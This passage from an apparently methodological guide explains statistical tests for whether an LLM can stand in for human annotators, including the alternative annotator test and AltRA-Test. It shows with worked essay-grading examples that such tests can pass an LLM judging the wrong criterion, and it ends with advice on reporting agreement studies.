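2. The researcher leaves out one person and measures, for each item, how well that person's label and the LLM's label match the labels of the remaining people.
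3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test shows whether the LLM's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the LLM's lower cost. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
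5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

This test is more informative than a fixed cut-off because it compares the LLM with real people on the same items. On nine of ten data sets, at least one of the six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed with at least one type of prompt.

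The test uses only the labels, so an LLM can pass while applying the wrong criterion. Suppose three expert graders judge argument without error, and an LLM judges only language, as Rater B does. In the first batch of 100 essays, the LLM does at least as well as the left-out grader on 92 essays (a share of 0.92), and the grader does at least as well as the LLM on all 100 (a share of 1.00). With the recommended margin of 0.2 for experts, the LLM wins against all three graders and passes. It would also pass with a margin of 0.15, but not 0.1. In the second batch, where its share is 0.50, it fails with all three margins.

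In one real data set, people rated machine-written summaries for consistency with the original text and gave 89% of them the top score. Mistral 7B also gave mostly top scores and passed the test on consistency, although its scores across all four rated qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each quality separately and offer a correction for unbalanced labels. Both precautions help, but neither shows why a model chose a label.

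A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), works when different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The LLM passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. With a standard prompt, 18 LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. On a set of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

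The LLM that judges only language would fail this version of the test against three perfect graders, because the margin allows for disagreement among the graders and they have none. But if each grader makes independent mistakes on 8% of essays, the LLM agrees with each grader exactly as often as the graders agree with one another, and alpha is about 0.71 with or without it. The LLM would then pass, given enough essays. The test therefore cannot distinguish a grader who makes occasional mistakes from an LLM that judges a different quality.

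Omar and colleagues warn that the test cannot detect errors that the LLM shares with people, and that a pass means little if the people hardly agree. They recommend using it only when human alpha is at least 0.2 and reporting that alpha beside the result. A pass can also hide poor agreement with some of the human raters. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four LLMs passed against all the raters together, but three of them failed against the Latinx raters. An LLM that raises agreement may also hide real variation in people's views, so Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test that fails an LLM if it raises agreement too much.

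A programme that passes an LLM should therefore also compare its reasons with people's and test it on paired versions of the work.

### Reporting the study

A good report gives readers what they need to judge the agreement for their purpose. It should include the raters' background, the full score table, the agreement before any discussion, and what the researchers learned about the raters' reasons. For an LLM rater, it should also give the model version, the prompt and the number of runs. If the researchers used the alternative annotator test, Calderon and colleagues advise reporting the margin and the reason for it, the agreement among the human raters, the share of them the LLM won against, and the LLM's average probability of doing at least as well as a human rater.

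The following paragraph is a model for a study with two human raters. The study and all its numbers are invented.

Two English teachers, each with at least five years' experience and three hours of training on the rubric, independently marked 200 randomly chosen essays as pass or fail. The rubric covers only argument, and the college uses the marks only to invite students to a free writing course. The researchers set a minimum κ of 0.60 before marking began, because a mistaken invitation does little harm and students who pass can also ask to join. Both teachers passed 110 essays and both failed 60, while the first alone passed 16 and the second alone passed 14. Agreement was 85%, with κ = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.79). Before any discussion, both teachers wrote down their main reason for each mark on the 30 disputed essays and on 60 randomly chosen essays with matching marks.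 Two coders who did not know the marks classified the reasons (κ = 0.78). The teachers' main reasons differed on 18 of the 60 matching essays (30%, interval 20% to 43%), usually because the first cited the argument and the second cited the grammar. The researchers then took 40 essays that both teachers had passed and added grammar errors that left the meaning clear. Six weeks later, the first teacher passed 38 of the altered essays and the second passed 27. The researchers added an instruction to ignore such errors and retrained both teachers with explained examples. On 100 new essays, marked independently, κ was 0.72, and the main reasons differed on 5 of 50 matching essays. The published data include the original marks and reasons for the first 200 essays, and the marks the teachers later agreed on through discussion. The researchers did not compare the marks with students' later coursework,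 so the study does not support using the marks for admission.
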